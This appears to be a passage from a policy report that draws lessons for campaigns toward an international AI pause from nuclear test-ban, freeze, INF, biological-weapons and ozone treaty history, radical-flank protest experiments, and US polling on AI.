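Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. One American test in the Pacific in 1954 was about as powerful as 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and probably contributed to one man's death. People far from the test sites began to worry about strontium-90, a radioactive by-product that was getting into food.

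Campaigners wanted every country to stop testing nuclear weapons. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, took up the idea. In 1957 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) published a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. The historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *Looking Back* that it called for all countries to suspend tests immediately, as a first step toward broader arms control.

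The Soviet government first proposed a test ban in 1955, in a package that also required closing all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, regard that offer as propaganda. On 31 March 1958 Moscow made an offer that was harder to dismiss, announcing that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same.

Private records show that this put pressure on the US government. In 1954 President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned advisers that without some step towards arms control the United States could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies. An American negotiator interviewed for ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) also remembered the pressure,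 and said the demonstrations were bigger in England than in the United States. Dulles had no reason to flatter protesters in a closed meeting, so his remarks are good evidence that the protesters helped put a test ban on the American agenda.

Eisenhower also had a selfish reason to agree. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him in March 1958 that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon, so a halt would preserve its lead. State Department analysts thought the Soviet Union saw a ban as a way to stop more countries from getting the bomb without giving up much itself. So the protesters were pressing for a ban that both governments could see advantages in.

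### A halt without inspectors

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through their last tests in September and October and then stopped.

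The moratorium lasted nearly three years, although the three governments never agreed on inspections. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union started testing again. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the case as a success that ended in failure, and attributes the failure to uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to resume, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public.

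The Soviet resumption was a breakout in the sense used in the models above, but it left the United States plenty of time to respond. The United States tested underground within weeks and waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. The Soviet head start wasn't decisive. Countries that had paused AI development might have much less time to respond to a breakout, especially if AI systems could do the research themselves.

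### Three inspections or seven

Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The two sides then argued for four years over how many visits to allow each year (Burr and Montford; *Time*, *Test Ban Chronology*).

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | Officials discuss about 100 | "No large number" |
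| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Drops underground tests from the ban | None |

The American figure of 20 visits was meant to cover a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If ten of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would find at least one test about 27 per cent of the time, seven visits 53 per cent, and 20 visits 90 per cent. Inspectors with good intelligence would do better. The difference between three and seven visits therefore mattered, but even three would have made a long series of secret tests risky.

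The Americans had also overestimated how hard it was to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. After a series of underground tests in 1958, an Air Force office concluded that this was much harder than the Geneva scientists had thought. But the office had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Soviet scientists correctly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Governments negotiating over AI could make the same kind of error if each relied on secret estimates of what the other could hide.

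Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had another reason to refuse inspectors. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear fits Coe and Vaynman's account of why states refuse inspections. He also had grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower hoped that inspections would help to open up Soviet society. Better seismographs would have narrowed the dispute, but Khrushchev would still not have wanted foreigners near his weapons.

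Public opinion affected the terms at one point. In January 1959 John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning only atmospheric tests until the experts had settled the question of underground ones. Dulles thought this was politically impossible, because the Russians could break off the talks and let the United States take all the blame. Eisenhower offered something very similar in April, so American worries about public relations delayed the proposal by about three months. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until 1963. Soviet policy therefore held up this compromise for about four years, much longer than any pressure from campaigners did.

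### The partial ban of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reach an agreement, but they soon disagreed over inspections again. Khrushchev believed that the Americans would accept two to four a year and had persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three. He felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In April 1963 he spent six hours with Khrushchev and persuaded him that the quarrel was an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech and supplied a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter used for the address at American University on 10 June. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. According to Wittner, Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger doubted that the State Department would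 ever have suggested such a speech.

Cousins is the clearest case of an activist directly helping to produce a treaty. But he could do this because both leaders trusted him and wanted a deal, and most campaigners don't have those advantages. He was also acting more as an envoy than as a protester.

In July, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection but accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside. Negotiators finished the text in ten days. Kennedy hoped the treaty would also slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, while the Soviet government worried about West Germany.

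Kennedy still needed two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. Cousins ran a citizens' committee that campaigned for ratification, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy had also won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty, by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, though France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The superpowers tested underground for about three more decades, and Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty made a full ban less likely by removing what the public most disliked about testing. SANE had used concern about fallout to build support for disarmament, but many of its supporters mainly wanted the fallout to stop. An AI campaign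 built on anger about electricity bills or chatbots could similarly lose its supporters once those complaints were resolved.

### The nuclear freeze

In the late 1970s several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, persuaded them to ask both countries to stop. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told a meeting in December 1979 that most Americans would agree with a mutual halt. The resulting campaign called on both superpowers to immediately stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

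Forsberg was right that the public would support a nuclear freeze. In five polls in 1983, an average of 72 per cent supported it and 20 per cent opposed it. Nearly a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and voters that autumn approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but the Senate defeated one. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and lost the presidential election. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze, and the movement faded after 1984.

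The freeze was easy to explain, applied to both sides and had overwhelming public support, but the government still refused it. The public support that AI campaigners cite from polls may likewise not be enough to persuade a government.

The campaign did frighten the White House, though. President Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told Wittner that officials saw it as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. They set up an interagency group to oppose it and sent officials around the country to give speeches. In April 1982, soon after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began telling the public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Strategic arms talks opened shortly afterwards.

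The movement also had influence through Congress. Reagan wanted 200 new MX missiles and eventually got money for 50. In Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, McFarlane explains that the administration needed a credible arms control policy to get even those 50 through Congress. A legislature that controls something the president wants can therefore turn public concern into diplomacy, even if it can't negotiate a treaty itself.

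*Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018) summarises the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's research on the campaigns against nuclear testing and for a nuclear freeze. He found that protest could strongly affect whether governments negotiated and could help a treaty through the Senate, but had little influence on the details of the negotiations. The freeze campaign made the Reagan administration start talks earlier than it had planned, and the test-ban campaign made Eisenhower give priority to a subject he wouldn't have chosen. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998), a statistical analysis of American decisions during the Cold War, also found that protest was a significant source of willingness to seek strategic arms talks.

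Knopf took part in the freeze campaign as a student, which might incline him to think it mattered, but his conclusion is not very favorable to it. His statistics cover only one country's willingness to negotiate, so they can't show whether protest produced better treaties or changed Soviet policy.

A government that enters talks may also use them for its own purposes. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that after the backlash of the early 1980s, Reagan's team redefined "strategic stability" to make its own arms control agenda look legitimate. Both superpowers used the phrase to advance competing aims. If public pressure pushed the United States into AI talks, its negotiators might likewise use them to try to lock in the American lead.

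### Who deserves credit for the INF treaty?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty grew out of a separate dispute over missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 missiles that could hit Western Europe. In 1979 NATO responded by deciding to deploy 572 American missiles unless negotiations made this unnecessary, and millions of Western Europeans protested.

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. These made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the two countries' nuclear arsenals (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021). But the treaty eliminated a whole class of weapons, and its inspections were far more intrusive than Khrushchev would have accepted.

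There is good evidence that protesters influenced the original American offer. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. That night one of his officials joked to a leading campaigner that the government had taken the idea from the protesters' banners. Reagan later wrote that it came from the politics of nuclear weapons in Western Europe.

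Some officials hoped the zero option would fail. Thomas Graham, who worked at the American arms control agency, told Wittner that the offer was meant to make sure the talks failed and the new missiles were deployed. Others denied this, and Reagan seems to have wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. But Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted that she had accepted the zero option in the hope that the Soviets never would.

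The Americans had made their public offer partly for show, but when Gorbachev was ready to accept it in 1987, they could hardly refuse. George Shultz, the secretary of state, thought that going back on it would be "political dynamite". An American president could become bound in the same way by offering China a mutual AI pause while expecting China to say no.

The rival explanation is that American weapons forced the Soviet Union to negotiate, which President George H.W. Bush summed up as "peace through strength". It has some merit. The protesters wanted to keep the new missiles out of Europe, and they failed. One type, the Pershing II, could reach Soviet targets in under 15 minutes, and Gorbachev wrote that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". If the protesters had succeeded, he would have had less reason to give up the SS-20s.

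But when the missiles arrived in late 1983, the Soviet leaders of the time faced the same threat as Gorbachev and walked out of the talks without an agreement. The broader claim that Reagan's planned missile defence system frightened Moscow into a deal is weaker still. Gassert and colleagues cite research by Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, who found that Soviet experts had decided by early 1987 that the system wouldn't work in the foreseeable future. This made it easier for Gorbachev to stop insisting that Reagan give it up first.

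Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 therefore best explains the timing. He wanted to end an arms race that he thought was dangerous and ruinous for the Soviet economy. The historian Melvyn Leffler also credits Reagan, but for his goodwill and desire to negotiate, which reassured Gorbachev.

Wittner replies that the disarmament movement influenced Gorbachev as well. Gorbachev met its leaders often and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, though a politician courting Western opinion had good reason to praise Western activists. World opinion was one of several reasons for his decision to separate the European missiles from the other issues. He told the Politburo on 26 February 1987 that the move would be a response to world opinion, but he also complained that the talks were reaching a dead end, according to the record in the National Security Archive's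 *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*.

Most plausibly, protest helped produce the American offer and made it hard to withdraw, the new missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to accept it, and Gorbachev chose to do so. Wittner goes too far when he writes that the freeze campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. By then the Cold War was over and the Soviet Union was collapsing, and either could have ended the arms race without a freeze campaign.

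In both nuclear cases, the movements were strong in the West but had little freedom to organise in the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders could use Western protest to press Western governments, as they did in 1958, without facing much pressure at home. Campaigners for an AI treaty have a similar problem with China. They may persuade an American president to make an offer, but whether China accepts it will depend mostly on what its leaders already want.

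The INF treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it. The treaty had also never bound China, which was building the kind of missiles the two signatories had given up. A treaty between the two leading AI powers would face the same strain if a third country caught up.

### When scientists stopped themselves

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could accidentally create dangerous bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

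Nobody inspected the laboratories, but the field was small enough for researchers to know what their rivals were doing, and most of them depended on public grants that funders could withdraw. They also held back out of self-interest, because they feared that politicians would write harsher rules if they didn't act first.

Here advocacy led unusually directly to the result, because the people calling for restraint were the ones who had to stop. The nearest equivalent in AI is the 2026 statement by employees of frontier companies. But Berg's group asked for a short delay to a few types of experiment, when the technique had no commercial products. The moratorium lasted seven months, and no country expected to lose a strategic contest because of it.

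### A ban that nobody could check

President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union. Scientists such as Matthew Meselson had lobbied his administration, and public anger about chemical and biological weapons was growing after an Army nerve agent apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah. Nixon's advisers also thought that the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear bombs, and that an American programme might show poorer countries how to make biological weapons.

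Three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government soon expanded its programme in secret, partly because its scientists believed that genetic engineering would produce better weapons. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research.

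In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia didn't admit to the programme until 1992.

Advocates of a ban on biological weapons got the treaty they wanted, the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union, one of its main parties, violated it for nearly 20 years. This is the strongest historical argument against signing an AI agreement first and working out verification later. It also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers, since one defector revealed a great deal, but far too late. A secret laboratory is easier to hide than a data centre with 100,000 chips, but research on training methods is much closer to biological weapons research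 in how easily it can be hidden.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful agreement of the group. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. American consumers began to avoid the sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them without waiting for other countries.

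This unilateral limit helped produce an international agreement. American chemical companies faced possible new rules at home and didn't want to compete with foreign producers who had none, so in 1986 they publicly backed international controls. DuPont, the largest producer, also expected to sell substitutes. The protocol first required countries to halve their use of the main gases, and later amendments phased them out almost completely.

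The United States would have gained from the Montreal Protocol even if few others had joined, because officials expected the health benefits to far exceed the costs. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries later paid poorer ones to comply. This made it self-enforcing in Barrett's sense. Verification was fairly easy because few companies made the ozone-depleting gases and scientists could measure them in the air. In 2018 researchers noticed an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions fell again.

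Supporters of a national AI limit could cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that acting first can lead other countries to follow. For this to work with AI, the companies under the limit would have to be unable to escape it by moving, and decide that binding their competitors was easier than getting the limit repealed. AI also has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, unless customers come to see narrower or older models as good enough.

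### A treaty without the countries that matter

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons outright. 122 countries voted for it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. According to Knopf, supporters expected this and hoped the vote would gradually strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons. They had built support by briefing diplomats on what a nuclear war would do. Knopf suggests that those briefings may have reduced the risk of war more than the treaty itself, at least in the short run.

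Campaigners could probably get a similar AI treaty through the United Nations without American or Chinese support. That treaty would not stop any frontier training. It might stigmatise superintelligence over several decades, but that would be little help to people who expect superintelligence much sooner. Of all these cases, the earlier treaty comes closest to showing what happens when advocates win over most governments but not the ones that have the technology.

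### Was it the treaty or American power?

Supporters of an AI treaty often cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that American power did much more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It argues that most American allies didn't build them because they expected the United States to defend them, while countries such as North Korea and Pakistan built the bomb anyway. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty, bringing the total to nine.

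Alliances with the United States deserve part of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan both took steps towards a bomb in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked alongside those alliances, and in Taiwan, findings by international inspectors helped to alert Washington. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty, so they are evidence that it failed to attract every country, not that its members ignore it. North Korea did join, but it broke the treaty's rules and then left.

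Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Far fewer did, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may not be the reason, because countries with no interest in the bomb were the most willing to promise not to build one. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in a 2016 statistical study, and still found that members of the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. It is difficult to correct for what governments secretly wanted, so their result is good evidence that the treaty had some effect, but not a precise measure of it.

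The Free Beacon argues more convincingly that the United States can't offer the same kind of guarantee for AI. An American promise of protection could reassure South Korea but not China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained weaker countries and let five powers keep their nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the two strongest countries, the United States and China. The test ban and the INF Treaty are better precedents for restraining the strongest powers, and neither depended on one party protecting the other.

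### How far the comparison goes

Hostile governments have accepted mutual limits, protest has sometimes pushed them into talks, and a determined state has cheated for years on a treaty that had no inspections. These cases show what is possible, but there are only seven or eight of them and they differ in almost every respect, so they can't show how much a campaign raises the chance of an agreement.

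People also tend to remember the cases that produced a treaty. Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a year and a half from 1985, but the Reagan administration never joined him. This halt is much less famous than the 1958 moratorium, although it began in almost the same way. Anyone who looked only at signed treaties would overestimate how often rivals reciprocate unilateral gestures.

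Protest and negotiation can also have a common cause. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both the public and Kennedy and Khrushchev, so some of the progress toward a test ban in 1963 would probably have happened without any campaign. Private records help to separate the influence of protest from that of the crisis, because they show what officials were worried about when they made decisions. Historians had to wait decades for the most useful documents on the test ban. Nobody has comparable records yet of what American or Chinese leaders think about calls to pause AI.

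The largest difference between frontier AI and the technologies limited by earlier treaties is commercial. Nuclear tests and medium-range missiles earned no revenue, and chemical companies could replace chlorofluorocarbons with other products. Frontier AI is the main business of some very valuable companies, and governments expect it to strengthen their economies and armies. Kennedy won over the generals by letting them keep testing underground. A president who wanted an AI treaty would have to satisfy the companies as well as the military. The obvious concessions, such as exemptions for secret military work or permission to keep improving training methods, could leave the most dangerous development outside the treaty.

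## Experiments and surveys on public opinion

Historical cases rarely show whether a campaign changed public opinion or grew because opinion had already changed. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations because researchers randomly assign the messages people hear. The best experiments on how radical campaigners affect moderate ones concern climate change and animal rights, so applying their results to AI requires assuming that people judge AI campaigners in similar ways.

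### Tactics and demands

Campaigners can be radical in their demands or their tactics. Most advocates of an AI pause make a strict demand but use ordinary tactics, such as marches, letters and petitions.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effects of demands and tactics separately in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table gives average support for the moderate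 group, out of 100.

| First group's demand | First group is peaceful | First group uses radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderates from 69.3 to 73.2. This increase is about 0.14 standard deviations, less than the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect. The radical demand raised support by about half a point, which could easily be chance.

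PauseAI most resembles the peaceful group that wanted to end fossil fuels within a year. After reading about that group, participants gave the moderates 70.2, compared with 68.4 when a peaceful group made the milder demand. The animal-rights experiment also showed a slight gain for the moderates, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. These results provide little evidence that a strict demand makes milder proposals look reasonable, and none that it makes them look extreme.

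The strict demand did hurt the group that made it. In the animal-rights experiment, support for a group that wanted to end all use of animals was about 1.1 standard deviations lower than support for one that wanted better conditions on farms. Radical tactics, such as blocking traffic and dousing streets with blood, lowered support by only about 0.5 standard deviations. AI campaigners would lose a similar amount of support to the strict animal-rights group if the public found a pause as extreme as a world without meat or milk. The polls below suggest that most Americans don't find slowing AI extreme, even if some senators do.

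Simpson and colleagues also asked about wider goals, such as climate policy and eating less meat. Radical tactics made the moderate group more popular but didn't change support for these goals. They add that participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which probably sharpened the contrast and favoured the moderates.

### Do moderates gain outside the laboratory?

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) compares surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

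A UN climate summit was taking place at the same time and could explain the rise. The better evidence for a radical flank effect is that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, though not of climate policy. Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the surveys, also saw weak signs of polarisation, as people who were already cool towards environmental groups turned slightly further against climate policy.

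Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, got different results in two countries. They measured support by asking people whether they would join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts. In Britain, 485 people read about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Support for the peaceful main group was 0.50 standard deviations higher when the other group was violent than when it was peaceful. In the United States, 455 people read about two groups opposed to fracking. The peaceful group did not gain significantly when the other group was violent, but support for the violent group was 0.54 standard deviations lower than when both groups were violent.

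What moderates say about radicals may matter more. In the preregistered Austrian experiment *They're going too far*, 1,407 adults read about a moderate climate group that endorsed or criticised the actions of either a radical or a peaceful group. Support for the moderates was nearly half a standard deviation higher when they criticised a radical group than when they criticised a peaceful one. Endorsing the radicals gained them almost nothing, and criticising a peaceful group didn't help them at all. If the same holds for AI advocacy, moderates have little to gain from publicly attacking PauseAI while it keeps to peaceful protest.

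In a much larger experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no increase in support for a more moderate group. 8,001 French people saw either no protest or one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the loss grew with the extremity of the protest. This experiment had more participants than all the studies above combined, so it is doubtful that radical tactics reliably help moderates.

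Any effect may also fade quickly and depend on the audience's politics. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to rate 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments on climate protest. In the month after heavier coverage of the radical group Last Generation, articles and comments in left-leaning outlets became more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future than coverage of that group alone would predict. Comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The gains disappeared over longer periods. An American AI campaign that pleased Democrats but annoyed Republicans would do little for a treaty, which needs votes from both parties in the Senate.

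All these experiments and surveys measured what the public thought of activist groups or their causes. None tested legislators, who may react differently because they have to vote on a strict proposal or explain why they won't.

### Messages about AI

Researchers can test part of the disagreement among advocates about mentioning extinction. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants still worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

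This removes the objection that talking about extinction distracts people from concerns about jobs or discrimination. It doesn't show that the message produces support for a treaty. It is also compatible with the British trial in which the extinction message motivated people least, since someone can become more worried about a danger without feeling able to do anything about it.

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans to test messages about rivalry with China. Some participants received a nationalist message, a warning about the dangers of an arms race or an appeal to common humanity. The messages did little to change people's preferences. On average, participants weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The experiment took place years before most people had used a chatbot,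 so it is now mainly of historical interest, but recent polls show the same combination of views.

Three small pilots posted on internet forums tried more dramatic messages. In two of them, people imagined being an American president who had to decide whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Two of the pilots found no significant change in attitudes and the third found a barely significant one, but all three were too small to show whether such messages change attitudes. They had 39, 40 and 42 participants, and with about 20 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect as small as that of radical tactics in the climate experiment would require about 800 people in each group.

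A more useful experiment would show one group a call for a unilateral pause, another a call for a mutual pause, and a third no call. Researchers would then ask everyone about safety testing and talks with China. This would test the radical flank argument and the complaint that people hear every call for a pause as a call for America to stop alone.

### How many Americans want AI to slow down?

Most Americans have wanted slower AI development since at least 2023. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 people that summer, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow it down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours tighter regulation, commissioned the poll.

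Pollsters without that interest have found similar views. In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Earlier in the year, 65 per cent of 1,330 adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

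However, a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll of 2,051 adults, which found that people wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely. This view is closer to pacing than to a prohibition. But "stopping AI" could suggest losing the chatbots people already use, so someone who rejects a complete stop might still accept a pause in training.

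Support for restricting superintelligence is also high, although the available figures come from polls for organisations that want restrictions. In another 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63 per cent of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence (Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*). In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable.

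That 64 per cent includes both people who want a conditional ban and people who want a permanent one. Their combined position is fairly close to the institute's own superintelligence statement, but the figure doesn't measure support for the inspections and penalties that would enforce a prohibition.

Extinction is not the danger that worries people most. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several possible consequences of AI, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results:

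| Possible consequence of AI | See a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| AI eliminates many jobs | 65% |
| People lose the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of the country sees a high risk of extinction, which may be enough people to sustain a movement. But a campaign that needed a majority would have to win over people who worry mainly about hacking and jobs. Hacking is better suited to a treaty than job losses are, because the United States and China could each see the other's most capable models as a threat to its computers. Governments can address job losses through taxes and domestic law, without negotiating with other countries.

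### Both caution and leadership

Politicians who oppose a slowdown can also cite public opinion, because many Americans want their country to lead in AI. In June 2026, 43 per cent of 3,488 adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence", according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too or not at all important.

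RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) seems to report much stronger feelings than Pew's survey, but the two probably found much the same opinion and divided the answers at different points. In RAND's survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. A 6 or a 7 could easily mean "somewhat important", and Pew's top two groups of answers together make 77 per cent.

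The same RAND survey also asked how important it was that someone monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78 per cent rated this at 6 or more. Since 72 per cent gave leadership a similar rating, at least half of the sample must have rated both highly. Many Americans therefore want both oversight and leadership.

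People can answer both questions this way without giving anything up, because neither question mentions what the other goal might require. The two goals are also compatible up to a point. A country can test its models carefully and still have the best ones, especially if it starts with a lead. People may also mean different things by leadership, such as better medicine, more jobs or a stronger army, and only some of these depend on training the next frontier model quickly.

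People care less about leading in AI when pollsters compare it with other goals. In the Associated Press poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The question's wording made caution easy to choose because it included a benefit of moving fast but no drawback of being careful.

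*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research poll that asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and the American lead. A majority chose stricter rules, even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In a separate survey a year earlier, a majority had also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development, so voters weren't indifferent to the competition.

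The forced choice still involved only a possible loss, and some people may not have believed it would happen. It also concerned rules in general, and a voter who accepts slower product launches might not accept a halt to training while China continues. CBS News found that most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, even though they also wanted development to slow down.

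A mutual limit that preserved the American lead would satisfy people who want both a limit and a lead, but it would be harder to win public support for a common ceiling that let China catch up. A poll that measured only support for "an AI treaty with China" would miss this difference, which could decide whether the public accepted the terms.

Americans may also disagree with experts about who is ahead. Pew Research Center found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Most published estimates put American models several months ahead. Voters who believe China is ahead might welcome a pause that stopped the gap from growing, or they might reject one that seemed to lock in a Chinese lead. A president who wanted a treaty would probably first have to persuade people that America was ahead.

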